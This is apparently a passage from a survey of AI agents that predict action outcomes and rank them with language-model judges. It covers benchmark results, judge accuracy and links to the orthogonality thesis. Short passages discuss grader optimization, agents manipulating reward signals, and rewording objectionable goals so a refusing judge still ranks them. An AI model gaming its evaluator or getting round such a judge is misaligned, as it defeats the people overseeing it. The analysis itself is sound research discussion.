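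Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, dispensed with the video. Their model takes the current image, a proposed sequence of robot movements and a question about the future, such as "Is the gripper touching the block?", and returns an answer. A developer describes each task as a list of questions Q, desired answers A\* and weights W, and the score of a plan is

> score(s, a) = Σ W_i · p(A\*_i | s, a, Q_i),

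where p is the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. One model therefore acts as predictor and judge. This means a developer can no longer inspect the predicted outcome, or tell whether a bad score came from a wrong forecast or a wrong reading of it.

Berg and colleagues built the system by training an existing vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on simulated robot recordings, with questions and answers generated from the simulator's exact object positions. On a simulated table of coloured blocks, it answered 92.9% of questions about the future correctly, and 88.3% with colour combinations it had not been trained on. When they used it to refine movements proposed by a simpler controller, average success rose from 14.4% to 81.6% on the table tasks and from 45.3% to 76.0% in a second simulator.

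A comparison system generated a video of the future and then answered questions about it. On four tasks with two stages each, the question-answering model averaged 56%, while the video system averaged 4%, as did the simple controller alone. This favours asking directly about what matters over generating a video first. However, the two systems also used different methods to improve a plan, so the format of the prediction may not explain the whole gap.

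Phone agents can use a similar approach. The predictor in *MobileWorldBench* (2025) represents the phone's next state internally, and a program can query it for a written description of that state or for yes-or-no answers about it. A user's goal can therefore involve details that an unprompted description would omit.

Berg and colleagues argue that any desired outcome can be written as a set of yes-or-no questions. For example, the diamond goal could become seven questions about whether there will be at least 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a million diamonds, each with a weight of 1. A million diamonds then scores 7 and one diamond scores 1. When the outcomes are certain, these scores rank them correctly, at least for amounts that fall between different thresholds.

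But the formula also multiplies by probabilities. A plan certain to make 1,000 diamonds scores 4, while a gamble with a 50% chance of making a million and otherwise none scores 3.5. Yet the gamble yields 500 times as many diamonds on average. With weights of 1, 9, 90 and so on, up to 900,000, each plan's score would equal its expected number of diamonds, and the gamble would score higher. The words "as many as possible" don't determine which set of weights is right. In the main experiments, people supplied the questions and weights by hand, so the robot's instructions were more detailed than a sentence from a user.

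Asking "Will the customer be satisfied?" is just as easy, but the model can learn to answer only if its training data contain the answers. The simulator could supply answers about the blocks because it tracked every block's position. Berg and colleagues report that general vision-language models could supply such answers from images with 87–92% accuracy, so they might replace the simulator for questions about visible things. For satisfaction, a company could use its customer surveys, and the agent would then be predicting survey answers. Ordinary goals can pose the same difficulty. *Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (2026) describes evaluating predicted futures as a central challenge in training robot predictors.

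### What the judge has to be shown

A judge can also lack information when the prediction is accurate, and a better model may not make up for this. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this on seven public datasets in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from the company Hosho. They gave the same judge each text twice, once with the material the text had to respect and once without it. Depending on the dataset, this material was a news article, retrieved passages or the user's instruction. Their judges assessed finished text instead of predicted outcomes, but the design isolates the effect of the information a judge is given.

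In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its sources gave no figure. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When given the sources as well, the same judge pointed to a passage giving a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The larger comparison used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it scored lower than the cheapest did with it. Three models are too few to establish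 a general limit, but the result fits the earlier argument about identical predictions, that a judge can't reliably report a difference its input doesn't contain.

The kind of extra material mattered too. Since many developers already have a correct answer to hand, Kumar and colleagues tried showing the judge such a reference, alone or with the source. The table gives balanced accuracy on two tasks:

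| Extra material shown to the judge | News summaries | Questions with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| The source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| A correct reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

When the judge graded summaries, giving it a reference summary undid most of the benefit of giving it the source. A good summary can include facts that another good summary leaves out, and the judge tended to flag facts missing from the reference as errors. The reference helped where only one answer was right, partly because a correct answer repeats it. An agent's goal can also allow one good outcome or many. "Leave the customer satisfied" allows many, so an example of a satisfied customer in the value prompt might lead the judge to mark down different but equally good results. The goal photographs used in robotics carry a similar risk, since each shows only one acceptable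 arrangement.

Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, but it made slightly more false complaints, and the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance. When they showed it everything except those sentences, false complaints nearly tripled. A short predicted outcome may therefore be enough if it contains the right sentences, but the predictor has to choose them before the judge reads anything.

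Stating the goal more exactly helped less. One experiment used instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as length or format. Asking the judge whether a response met every requirement, instead of whether it was good, lowered its rate of false complaints about satisfied requirements from 55% to 41%. But when the original model used the judge's reports to revise its responses, the revised responses were no better than with the vaguer question.

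In another experiment, the judge saw the user's general request but not the specific requirements. The share of requirements met fell 8 points after revision on the judge's advice, but rose about 6 points after an instruction to revise the same 300 responses without advice. In a version where the judge saw only the response, the share fell from 85% to 73% after one round of revision and to 68% after three. An agent that picks among predicted outcomes doesn't rewrite them, so the harm may differ in size. But the experiment shows that a judge given only part of a goal can do more harm than no judge.

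Kumar and colleagues report that only 32 of their 81 tested predictions met their targets, and the results on news summaries rely on another language model to match complaints to errors. The choice of judge also mattered once the material was available. When the problem was shown, advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly lowered a model's score on school mathematics, while advice from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it.

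### Building an agent for almost any goal

A judge that can rank outcomes by many different written goals is relevant to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defended. The thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary almost independently. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. One of Bostrom's examples is an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

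A year later, in *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong defended the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, for example because each check takes twenty years.

One of his arguments describes how to build such an agent. Suppose somebody builds an Oracle, an AI system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions, and connects it to an AI of human-level ability that has a goal G. The second system queries the Oracle about the consequences of each available action, then takes the action that best achieves G. The combined system pursues G with the Oracle's foresight. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must explain why nobody could build the Oracle, or why its answers would be useless to an agent with the wrong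 goal.

The agents described here have nearly the same structure, so the argument can be divided along the same lines:

1. A capable predictor forecasts the outcomes of actions accurately, whatever the goal.
2. The goal G can be represented in a form that an evaluator can use.
3. The evaluator ranks predicted outcomes by how well they meet G.
4. A search finds actions whose predicted outcomes the evaluator ranks highly.

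If all four premises hold, the agent will be good at achieving G. Replacing G with another goal that meets the second and third premises doesn't change the predictor or the search procedure, so their abilities carry over to the new goal.

A language-model judge mainly supports premise 3. It also gives some support to premise 2, because it lets an ordinary sentence serve as the representation. Armstrong assumed both premises by considering "measurable" goals, and he set aside the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols come to refer to things in the world. A judge that connects the words "red blanket" to an item on a predicted page provides a partial, practical answer to that problem. The judge does not support premise 1, and premise 4 depends on the proposer and the search rule.

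Armstrong's second system had to have the goal G already. A judge removes this requirement too, because it only has to tell which outcomes serve G. Similarly, a vegetarian can work out from reviews which of two restaurants serves the better steak without wanting one. This doesn't settle whether the complete agent aims at G or only at a high evaluation. Turner calls the latter grader optimization.

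Existing web agents provide modest evidence for premise 3. Koh and colleagues used one judge for hundreds of different tasks and changed only the goal text. But the tasks were ordinary errands on shopping sites and forums, similar to things people have written about many times. They don't test goals as strange as counting sand, or goals that the judge's developers would consider harmful.

### A judge that disapproves of the goal

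Developers commonly train language models to refuse some requests and criticise some kinds of conduct. Such a model may not be neutral between goals, so premise 3 could fail for the goals that make the orthogonality thesis worrying.

How much this matters depends on how the disapproval affects the judge's scores. Suppose the goal is to sell as many overpriced subscriptions as possible, and three plans have true values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. If the judge refuses to answer, the search has no scores to use. If it deducts the same amount from every plan, their order doesn't change and the agent still pursues the goal. On a scale that stops at 0, however, a deduction of 0.9 would leave all three plans tied at 0.

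The deduction might instead grow with the plan's success, because selling more subscriptions does more harm. If the judge subtracts k times the plan's true value V, the score is (1 − k)V. The plans are still ranked correctly when k is below 1, all tie when k = 1, and are ranked in reverse when k is above 1, so the agent picks the least effective one. A judge might also penalize only the means. If the best plan involves lying and the second-best doesn't, a large enough penalty for lying makes the agent choose the second-best, and it then pursues a version of the goal restricted to honest means.

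A judge can therefore disapprove strongly of a goal and still guide the search accurately. To find out which pattern real judges follow, an experiment would have to give them the same outcomes under acceptable and objectionable goals and compare the rankings.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that it claims only that a suitable agent is possible for each goal. If one judge refuses, another might cooperate, and a developer could use a model without the training that leads to refusals, or a hand-written function. A user might also find a harmless-sounding text that produces the same ranking, which is enough for the goal to be expressible. This reply succeeds as a defence of the thesis, but the refusal still matters in practice because a user with access to only one judge can pursue only the goals for which that judge will rank outcomes.

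### The judge's understanding as a ceiling

Another objection is that the judge limits how well the agent can pursue a goal, however intelligent the rest of the system is. Suppose a predictor returns accurate molecular structures for 10,000 candidate drugs, but the judge can only sort them into "plausible" and "implausible". If it labels 2,000 of them plausible, the agent in effect picks one of those at random, and a more accurate predictor would not improve the choice.

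Kumar and colleagues state a general condition for avoiding this: an evaluator may treat two situations as the same only if they deserve the same verdict on every possible output. The drug judge fails because it treats cases of very different value as the same. Since a judge will draw finer distinctions for some goals than for others, the same predictor and search may produce an excellent agent for one goal and a mediocre agent for another. This is a weaker claim than that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal.

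Judging an outcome is often easier than producing it, just as a person can confirm that a key opens a lock without knowing how to cut the key. The predictor can also help by forecasting further ahead, until the consequences are easy to understand. For example, a judge that learns nothing from a molecular structure can still understand "80% of patients recovered". But a longer forecast has more room for error. The judge's limits therefore matter most when the consequences it could understand lie beyond the forecast horizon, or when there are none, as when the goal is to find the most elegant proof of a theorem.

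Armstrong's exclusion of overly complicated goals doesn't fully cover these cases. "Find the most elegant proof" is easy to state, but the results are hard to rank.

### Possible in principle and available in practice

Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that giving an agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong likewise concludes that the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals.

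Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, argued that this makes the thesis easy to misuse. If it means that powerful agents can have whatever goals powerful agents can have, it is trivially true. If it means that they can have any goal we don't yet know how to rule out, he considered it unlikely. He wrote that the enormous number of possible minds is weak support for this second claim, because there are also enormously many integers, and none has two different prime factorisations. He wanted researchers to work out which goals are possible.

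Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment and a defender of the thesis, replied that the point about the number of possible minds was meant to counter the assumption that all AI systems must want some particular thing, not to settle the matter. He put more weight on arguments that an agent would try to preserve its goal, and on mathematical models of agents that can do so.

A language-model judge changes the practical side of this dispute, because it lets people give an agent any of a large class of goals by writing a sentence. Studying which goals can be expressed this way is also a narrow version of the investigation that Geraschenko asked for, applied to one kind of agent. It suggests that the limits depend more on what the predictions contain and how finely the judge can rank them than on how intelligent the agent is. It leaves open which goals a different kind of agent could pursue.

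### Goals whose terms stop referring

Geraschenko's examples included an agent that maximises phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once believed burning materials released. He also asked whether an agent that makes paperclips might interpret the definition of a paperclip loosely once it learned that static electricity can hold paper together. Yudkowsky answered that he saw no difference in principle between paperclips and phlogiston, and pointed to the ontology identification problem.

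A goal can lose its meaning when the agent's model changes, which de Blanc called an ontological crisis. Defining the goal by the agent's raw inputs, such as a reward signal, can avoid this because those inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in that the agent may learn to manipulate.

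A goal written in words probably still works after a change of predictor in most everyday cases. For example, an agent can still follow "Keep the room at 20°C" as long as the new predictor's outcomes include the temperature.

A goal about phlogiston can't be expressed to a judge that reads it literally, because no accurate prediction will contain any phlogiston and every plan will get the same score. A more flexible judge might interpret "phlogiston" as flammable material and rank plans by that, but the agent would then act on an interpretation the user had never seen or approved.

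De Blanc's proposed method makes this translation using only the structure of the two models and ignores the names of their states, while a language-model judge works mainly from names and descriptions. If the software behind a support page fills in "Customer satisfied: yes" whenever a ticket closes, the judge may read that entry on a predicted page as evidence that the customer is satisfied. A structural comparison might show that the entry tracks closed tickets.

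With a judge, the crisis can also occur when a developer replaces the judge model. The new model may differ from the old one on whether burgundy is red, or whether sheets held together by static electricity count as clipped. The agent's effective goal then changes even though its wording stays the same. A developer could detect some of these changes by having both judges rank the same predicted outcomes and examining where the rankings differ.

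## Does showing the judge a predicted outcome lead to better actions?

If an agent that predicts outcomes and then judges them completes more tasks than an agent that does neither, the predictions may not be the reason, because the judge might choose just as well from a plain list of candidate actions. To test this, researchers have to give a judge the same candidates with and without predictions. In a 2024 comparison of this kind on shopping pages, predictions helped. Experiments in 2026 on desktop computers and phones found little or no benefit, in one case even when the judge saw the real outcomes.

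### WebDreamer

Gu and colleagues named the system in the shopping example WebDreamer. Before it predicts any outcomes, a model uses a second prompt to remove candidate actions that are very unlikely to help. The prompt includes instructions to keep indirect steps that might be useful later, and to keep at least one action. The program then simulates each remaining candidate several times, because one action could lead to different pages. To simulate more than one step, a model also proposes the next action on the predicted page, and the predictor describes its result.

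The judge rates each simulation 1, 0.5 or 0, the same scale as in Koh and colleagues' agent, and the candidate's score is the average of these ratings. The score of 0.8 for "Electronics" could come from three "success" answers and two "on track" answers. The agent stops when the proposer declares the task finished, when it reaches a step limit, or when it has repeated an action more than three times.

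Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a *reactive* agent, which acts without looking ahead, and with the tree search of Koh and colleagues, which visits the real pages. They used 233 tasks from VisualWebArena and two benchmarks on live websites, where tree search is not practical. The table gives success rates with GPT-4o as the predictor and a horizon of one step:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reactive | WebDreamer | Tree search |
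|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | – |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | – |

WebDreamer completed 14, 11 and 5 more tasks than the reactive agent in the three comparisons. If the runs were independent, each gain would be smaller than two standard errors, so none is conclusive alone, but all three are in the same direction. WebDreamer was also much faster than tree search, which has to take extra actions and backtrack. An average task on the shopping site took 88 seconds for the reactive agent, 179 for WebDreamer and 786 for tree search.

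### What the predictions contributed

The reactive agent has no judge, so these gains could come from the judging alone. Gu and colleagues tested this on the VisualWebArena shopping tasks by removing the predictions and having the judge evaluate each candidate action directly. The resulting agent did slightly better than the reactive one but much worse than the full system.

With GPT-4o still as the judge, using a much smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, as the predictor reduced success on VisualWebArena from 23.6% to 17.2%, about the same as for the reactive agent. The predictions therefore seem to have affected the agent's choices. But the drop could also occur if good predictions added nothing and bad ones misled the judge. Only the shopping tasks provide direct evidence that predictions are better than no predictions.

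Training improved the small predictor. Gu and colleagues had a program click, type and hover on pages across the web, and a larger model, Qwen2-VL-72B, described what changed after each action. They trained the small model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million of these examples. It reached 21.9% on VisualWebArena and was a better predictor than Qwen2-VL-72B on all three benchmarks. Its predictions were short and focused on what mattered for the task, whereas GPT-4o often added details about web addresses and page layout.

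A quicker test of the predictors was less informative. Gu and colleagues collected 141 situations from 44 tasks and checked whether the judge, using each model's predictions, scored the correct action at least as high as every wrong alternative. It did so in 80.9% of situations with both GPT-4o's predictions and those of the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B, although the two models differed by more than six points on real VisualWebArena tasks. The test counts ties as correct, so a predictor that made every action look equally promising would get a perfect score despite being useless to an agent.

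### Looking two or three steps ahead

When Gu and colleagues extended WebDreamer's horizon from one step to two and three on Online-Mind2Web, it still beat the reactive agent, but by a smaller margin. To predict a second step, a model has to choose an action on a predicted page. It tended to choose actions that would help with the task even when that page did not offer them.

Suppose the user wants a particular disk and the agent is considering "Office Products", which doesn't contain it. The simulation might still continue with a click on the disk. Both the wrong category and the correct one would then seem to lead to the right product. As the horizon grew, all the simulated futures began to look roughly right, so the judge had less to tell them apart.

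The imagined actions are at fault here. A judge that detected them could score them lower, but the warning in WebDreamer's value prompt did not prevent the decline. If imagined actions were the cause, a longer horizon should do less harm when every simulated action runs on a real computer.

### Real screenshots in place of predictions

Nguyen and colleagues ran that experiment on 360 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work in programs such as a browser, office software and an image editor. One model from Alibaba's Qwen family proposed three candidate actions at each step and then judged them. A separate model turned the chosen action into mouse and keyboard commands. The researchers ran each configuration three times, with a limit of 15 or 50 steps per task.

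In the true-future condition, the program executed each candidate action in a copy of the virtual machine, and the judge saw the resulting screenshots. For longer horizons, the proposer chose each further action from the real screen in that copy, so an action the screen did not offer would visibly fail. Fewer than 1% of the copied states differed from the live ones, mostly because a web page's colours or advertisements had changed. The predictor's share of the error, the first bracket in the earlier formula, was therefore close to zero.

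Nguyen and colleagues also rebuilt two systems that predict outcomes in words. One was WebDreamer, which they adapted from web pages to the desktop. The other was *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which lets the predictor consult tutorials so that its forecasts fit the software. R-WoM predicts one future per candidate and has the judge rank all the candidates together.

The first test used no tutorials, and a model called Qwen3-VL-32B filled all the language-model roles:

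| What the judge saw | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate actions only | 43.8% | 47.4% |
| WebDreamer predictions, horizon 1 | 41.4% | 47.0% |
| WebDreamer predictions, horizon 2 | 40.1% | 47.5% |
| R-WoM predictions, horizon 1 | 44.2% | 48.2% |
| R-WoM predictions, horizon 2 | 44.9% | 49.4% |
| True screenshots, horizon 1 | 44.7% | 46.8% |
| True screenshots, horizon 2 | 48.0% | 50.6% |

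WebDreamer brought no gain over the judge without predictions. The comparison is slightly unfair to WebDreamer, because it scores each predicted outcome separately on the three-level scale, while the judge without predictions sees all three candidates at once. The R-WoM rows are a closer comparison, with gains of 0.4 to 2.0 points, which are small compared with the variation between runs.

True screenshots helped only with two steps, where the gain at the 15-step limit was 4.2 points, or about 15 tasks. A single true screenshot made almost no difference, perhaps because the judge can usually guess what the next screen will look like but not whether the agent will be able to continue from there. The effect of the horizon also fits the explanation for WebDreamer's decline. Going from one step to two improved the results when the actions were real, but made WebDreamer's results slightly worse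 at the shorter limit.

### When the agent has a tutorial

Nguyen and colleagues then gave the agent a tutorial for each task. Annotators had found and checked 110 of these online, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other 250 after searching the web. The table shows success within 15 steps for three Qwen models. Every row except the first uses the tutorial in both the proposer and the judge:

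| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutorial, no judge | 29.0% | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Judge sees candidates only | 42.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% |
| R-WoM predictions, horizon 1 | 34.8% | 47.8% | 63.0% |
| True screenshots, horizon 1 | 40.7% | 49.4% | 62.8% |
| True screenshots, horizon 2 | 43.1% | 51.6% | 63.8% |
| True screenshots, horizon 3 | 41.4% | 50.5% | 63.6% |

With a tutorial, true screenshots gave no statistically significant improvement at any horizon, and the same was true with 50 steps. A tutorial already describes which action to take and often what will happen next, so seeing future screenshots adds little. Most of the tutorials' benefit came from better proposals. For the 32B agent, giving the tutorial only to the proposer raised success from 43.8% to 50.2%, while giving it only to the judge raised it to 45.2%.

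Mei and colleagues compared R-WoM with WebDreamer and with an agent that reads retrieved documents before acting. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this leaves out a judge that has the tutorial but no predictions. They added that comparison, giving the tutorial to the judge but not to the proposer. The 32B agent completed 45.2% of tasks without predictions and between 36.4% and 42.1% with R-WoM's predictions, depending on the horizon. They trace the loss to predictions of things that would not really happen. Their version of R-WoM is a reconstruction, although they discussed the details with its first author.

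Foresight clearly helped in some cases, though the averages don't show it. One task, in the astronomy program Celestia, was to travel to Neptune within five steps. The tutorial offered three ways to start the journey: pressing the G key, double-clicking, or right-clicking and choosing a menu item. It left out a click that the program needs before the G key works. The agent without foresight pressed G, which didn't work, and ran out of steps. The agent with true screenshots tried all three in copies of the machine, saw that only the right-click worked, and finished in four steps.

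Across all Celestia tasks, two-step screenshots raised the Qwen3.8-27B agent's success rate from 41.4% to 54.5%. But on 26 tasks in Lean, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, they lowered it from 28.2% to 16.7%, a difference of about three tasks. The steps of a proof may be harder to assess from a screenshot than the position of a planet, though the experiment did not test this.

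### Why accurate futures helped so little

Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash sort 2,116 failed attempts with true screenshots into nine categories by cause. The most common cause was misjudging whether the task was complete. Typically, the proposer suggested stopping and the judge agreed, although the task was unfinished. In one case the judge accepted a workspace in the code editor VS Code that still contained unwanted folders.

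The next most common failure was poor judgement of progress. The proposer had suggested a useful action, but the judge chose another, often one that had already failed. WebDreamer's value prompt also has the judge assess completion and progress, and even a perfect prediction can't compensate for errors in those assessments.

This evidence is limited because a language model sorted the failures, and its biases may have affected the results. Failed attempts also can't show how often the judge used the screenshots well. All the agents came from one family of models. A larger model, or one trained to compare predicted outcomes, might benefit more from seeing them than these judges, which were only prompted.

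*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from other families and let them decide when to look ahead. The models had to cross a frozen lake on a grid, push boxes onto targets, find their way around a house, or control a robot arm. At any point they could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before acting for real.

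Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two points for the other two, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Meta's Llama-4 Maverick simulated actions in over 99% of tasks, and its success fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 did so in about 21% of tasks. Its success rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake, where one wrong step ends the game. When the researchers required every model to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four tasks.

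Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help sort the reasons simulations helped or hurt. Simulations sometimes improved planning, but more often the agents repeated themselves or kept revising their plans. Tasks with more simulations also failed more often, although task difficulty could explain both. The losses may also arise because each simulated action in the published procedure uses up one of the agent's limited steps, leaving fewer for real actions.

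These agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it. Qian and colleagues recommend proposing several possibilities, simulating each and comparing the results, which is close to what WebDreamer does. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against leaving a model to work out how to use a simulator than against a fixed cycle of proposing, predicting and judging.

### A trained judge without predictions

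Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, gave the benefit of predictions a precise definition. They call it the *decision value* of a predictor:

> decision value = M(evaluator with predictions) − M(evaluator without predictions)

M is any measure of how well the agent chooses. The two evaluators must be given the same candidates and have the same training, so that only the predictions differ. Decision value depends on the evaluator as well as the predictor, since a prediction may help a weak evaluator but add nothing to a strong one.

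The first experiment used 3,000 recorded decisions on Android phones, with up to three candidate actions each, and a model that predicts the next screen as code. A choice counted as correct if it matched the recorded action. The proposer's top candidate was correct 43.8% of the time, and 56.1% of the candidate sets contained a correct action, so a perfect judge could have raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

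The researchers then gave the same predictions to different judges and compared the accuracy of each judge's choices with that of the proposer's favourite actions. Accuracy was 1.4 points lower with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the small model that had proposed the actions, but 1.7 points higher with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.5 points higher with Claude Opus 4.8. The gain with Opus 4.8 halved to 1.2 points when it received the predicted screens as plain text or a list of screen elements instead of code. Looking two or three steps ahead gave gains of 1.8 and 1.9 points, no better than looking one step ahead.

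None of these figures is a decision value, because each compares the judge with the proposer rather than with the same judge without predictions. To measure decision value, Tang and colleagues trained an evaluator on about 26,000 recorded decisions to score one candidate action at a time, given the goal and the current screen. They trained a second evaluator the same way but also showed it the predicted next screen.

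The comparison used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The proposer's own confidence scored 0.775 and the trained evaluator scored 0.957. Adding predictions had practically no decision value on this measure. It changed the trained evaluator's AUROC by −0.0003 in one test and +0.0005 in another, with an uncertainty of at most ±0.004.

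The measure has weaknesses, some of which Tang and colleagues acknowledge. AUROC pools candidates from different screens, whereas an agent only has to rank the candidates on its current screen. They found that evaluators with similar AUROC could differ in how many tasks they completed. An AUROC of 0.957 also left little room for improvement. If two routes lead to the same result, only the recorded one counts as correct.

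They therefore tested complete agents on 116 phone tasks, with three runs each:

| Proposer | Proposer's favourite | Prompted judge with predictions | Trained evaluator, no predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 18.1% | 25.3% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9% | 27.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.8% | 42.2% | 46.6% |

The trained evaluator did best with every proposer, although it was trained only on another model's proposals. The gap between the last two columns shows that a developer with recorded examples could do better by training an evaluator than by adding a predictor to a prompted judge. It doesn't measure the value of predicting, because the two columns differ in training as well as in predictions.

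On small web tasks, the result depended on the proposer. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the proposer, the judge with predictions completed 38.9% of tasks and the trained evaluator completed 32.0%. With the larger Qwen3-VL-235B, the judge completed 40.8% and the evaluator 44.4%. The judge with predictions also failed every task in a group involving dates, where the proposers' top-ranked actions had succeeded 85% and 90% of the time.

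A trained evaluator needs examples of correct actions, whereas a prompted judge with a predictor does not. Tang and colleagues' evaluator transferred to 14 Korean-language apps that were not in its training data, and it ranked candidates there better than any judge given predictions. But those apps still involved familiar kinds of phone use. For an unusual goal that a user has just written down, recordings of correct actions may not exist, and training on other goals may not help.

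### Why the results of 2024 and 2026 may differ

The choice of baseline explains part of the difference. WebDreamer reports its headline gains over an agent with no judge, while the later work measures what predictions add to a judge. But on the desktop tasks with a 15-step limit, Nguyen and colleagues' version of WebDreamer did no better than even the agent with no judge (41.4% against 42.5%). With a 50-step limit, it was ahead by about two points, compared with the six that Gu and colleagues found on VisualWebArena.

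How the judge compared candidates when it had no predictions may also matter. Gu and colleagues' judge evaluated each action separately. If it used the same three-level scale, many actions would have tied as "on track". A judge that compares candidates side by side, as in the desktop study, can break such ties without a prediction. Some of the predictions' apparent benefit in 2024 may have come from breaking ties.

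The base models had also changed, and a better proposer makes fewer mistakes for a judge to correct. In Tang and colleagues' phone tasks, the gain from a judge with predictions fell from 7.2 points with the weakest proposer to 3.7 and then 1.4 with stronger ones. Better proposers can't fully explain the desktop results, because true screenshots with two-step lookahead still added 4.2 points there. Foresight could still prevent some mistakes that the predictions in words did not.

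The kind of task may account for some of this. Many links on a shopping site describe the page they lead to, and a model trained on much of the web can predict that page fairly well. The effect of a click in a photo editor or a code editor is harder to predict, and sometimes hard to see even in a real screenshot. Gu and colleagues found a similar difference between websites. Extra training on a specific site helped their predictor on classified advertisements and shopping, but not on a forum with long, crowded pages.

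The remaining difference is the information the judge already had. A predictor works from a screen and an action that are also available to the judge, so its prediction adds no new evidence. It can help only by spelling out consequences the judge would otherwise have missed. Tutorials, recorded examples and true screenshots do add evidence. This fits the finding that true screenshots helped agents without tutorials but did little for agents with tutorials.

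No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations. An experiment could do this by repeating the original web tasks with a current model and a judge that ranks the candidates side by side, both with and without predictions.

Success rates also don't measure how well an agent avoids actions that can't be undone, which was Gu and colleagues' reason for predicting outcomes. Ordering the wrong disk counts as one failed task, and so does giving up. Predictions could therefore prevent some wrong orders without raising the success rate.

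## How accurate is the judge, and how accurate must it be?

How accurate a judge must be depends on how the search uses its answers and what the agent would use in place of the judge. In one early experiment, tree search needed a judge that was right about 90% of the time. A later agent benefited from a judge that was right only about 60% of the time, because the agent ran the chosen candidate before relying on it. Judges agree with people in roughly 80 to 94% of cases on finished computer tasks, but in a search they must also rate unfinished work and outcomes that have not happened.

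### The accuracy that tree search needs

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, set a judge's accuracy artificially and measured how well three kinds of search performed. The proposer, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries to answer questions in ordinary language and short Python programs to solve school mathematics problems. Best-of-n, which they call re-ranking, chose among five complete programs. In iterative correction, the proposer revised its best program for up to ten rounds. Tree search built each program a line or clause at a time, generated possible completions, and continued from the step with the best-scoring completion.

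The simulated judge started from a correct score s, computed by comparing each program's result with the known answer. It returned s with probability τ and otherwise returned the reversed score, 1 − s. With τ = 0.8, one score in five was reversed. If a correct program has s = 1, an incorrect one has s = 0, and a coin toss settles ties, the correct program beats the incorrect one with probability τ.

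Best-of-n improved steadily as the judge became more accurate. Tree search did worse than both other methods at every accuracy up to 80%, then improved sharply at 90% and began to beat them. On the database questions, no method beat the proposer's single most likely answer until the judge was about 80% accurate. Tree search was also at least 10 times slower. With real language models as judges, it took 263 to 405 seconds per question on one dataset, compared with 16 to 24 seconds for best-of-n.

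Tree search is more sensitive to judge errors than best-of-n because it acts on scores before a program is finished. One high score for a wrong partial program can lead the search to keep expanding it instead of the correct branch. In best-of-n, a wrong score affects only the choice among five finished programs.

The 90% level is a rough guide because the simulated errors were random and as large as possible. A real judge's errors may be smaller, but they often recur in similar cases. Even with a perfect judge, switching from best-of-n to tree search raised success on Spider, the easier of two sets of database questions, only from 71.0% to 76.2%.

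Chen and colleagues also measured how often real models gave a correct program a higher score than a wrong one:

| Judge | Spider | Bird (harder) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B, shown the program's result | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5, shown the program's result | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4 | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

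In half of 50 mistakes examined, CodeLlama-13B had preferred a query that could not run. Running the queries fixed many such mistakes, but it gave the judge real outcomes instead of predictions. With this help, GPT-3.5 judged with 90.0% accuracy on Spider, yet tree search solved slightly fewer questions than best-of-n (66.0% against 67.0%). These models are from 2023, and current ones would probably score higher.

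### Choosing between programs before running them

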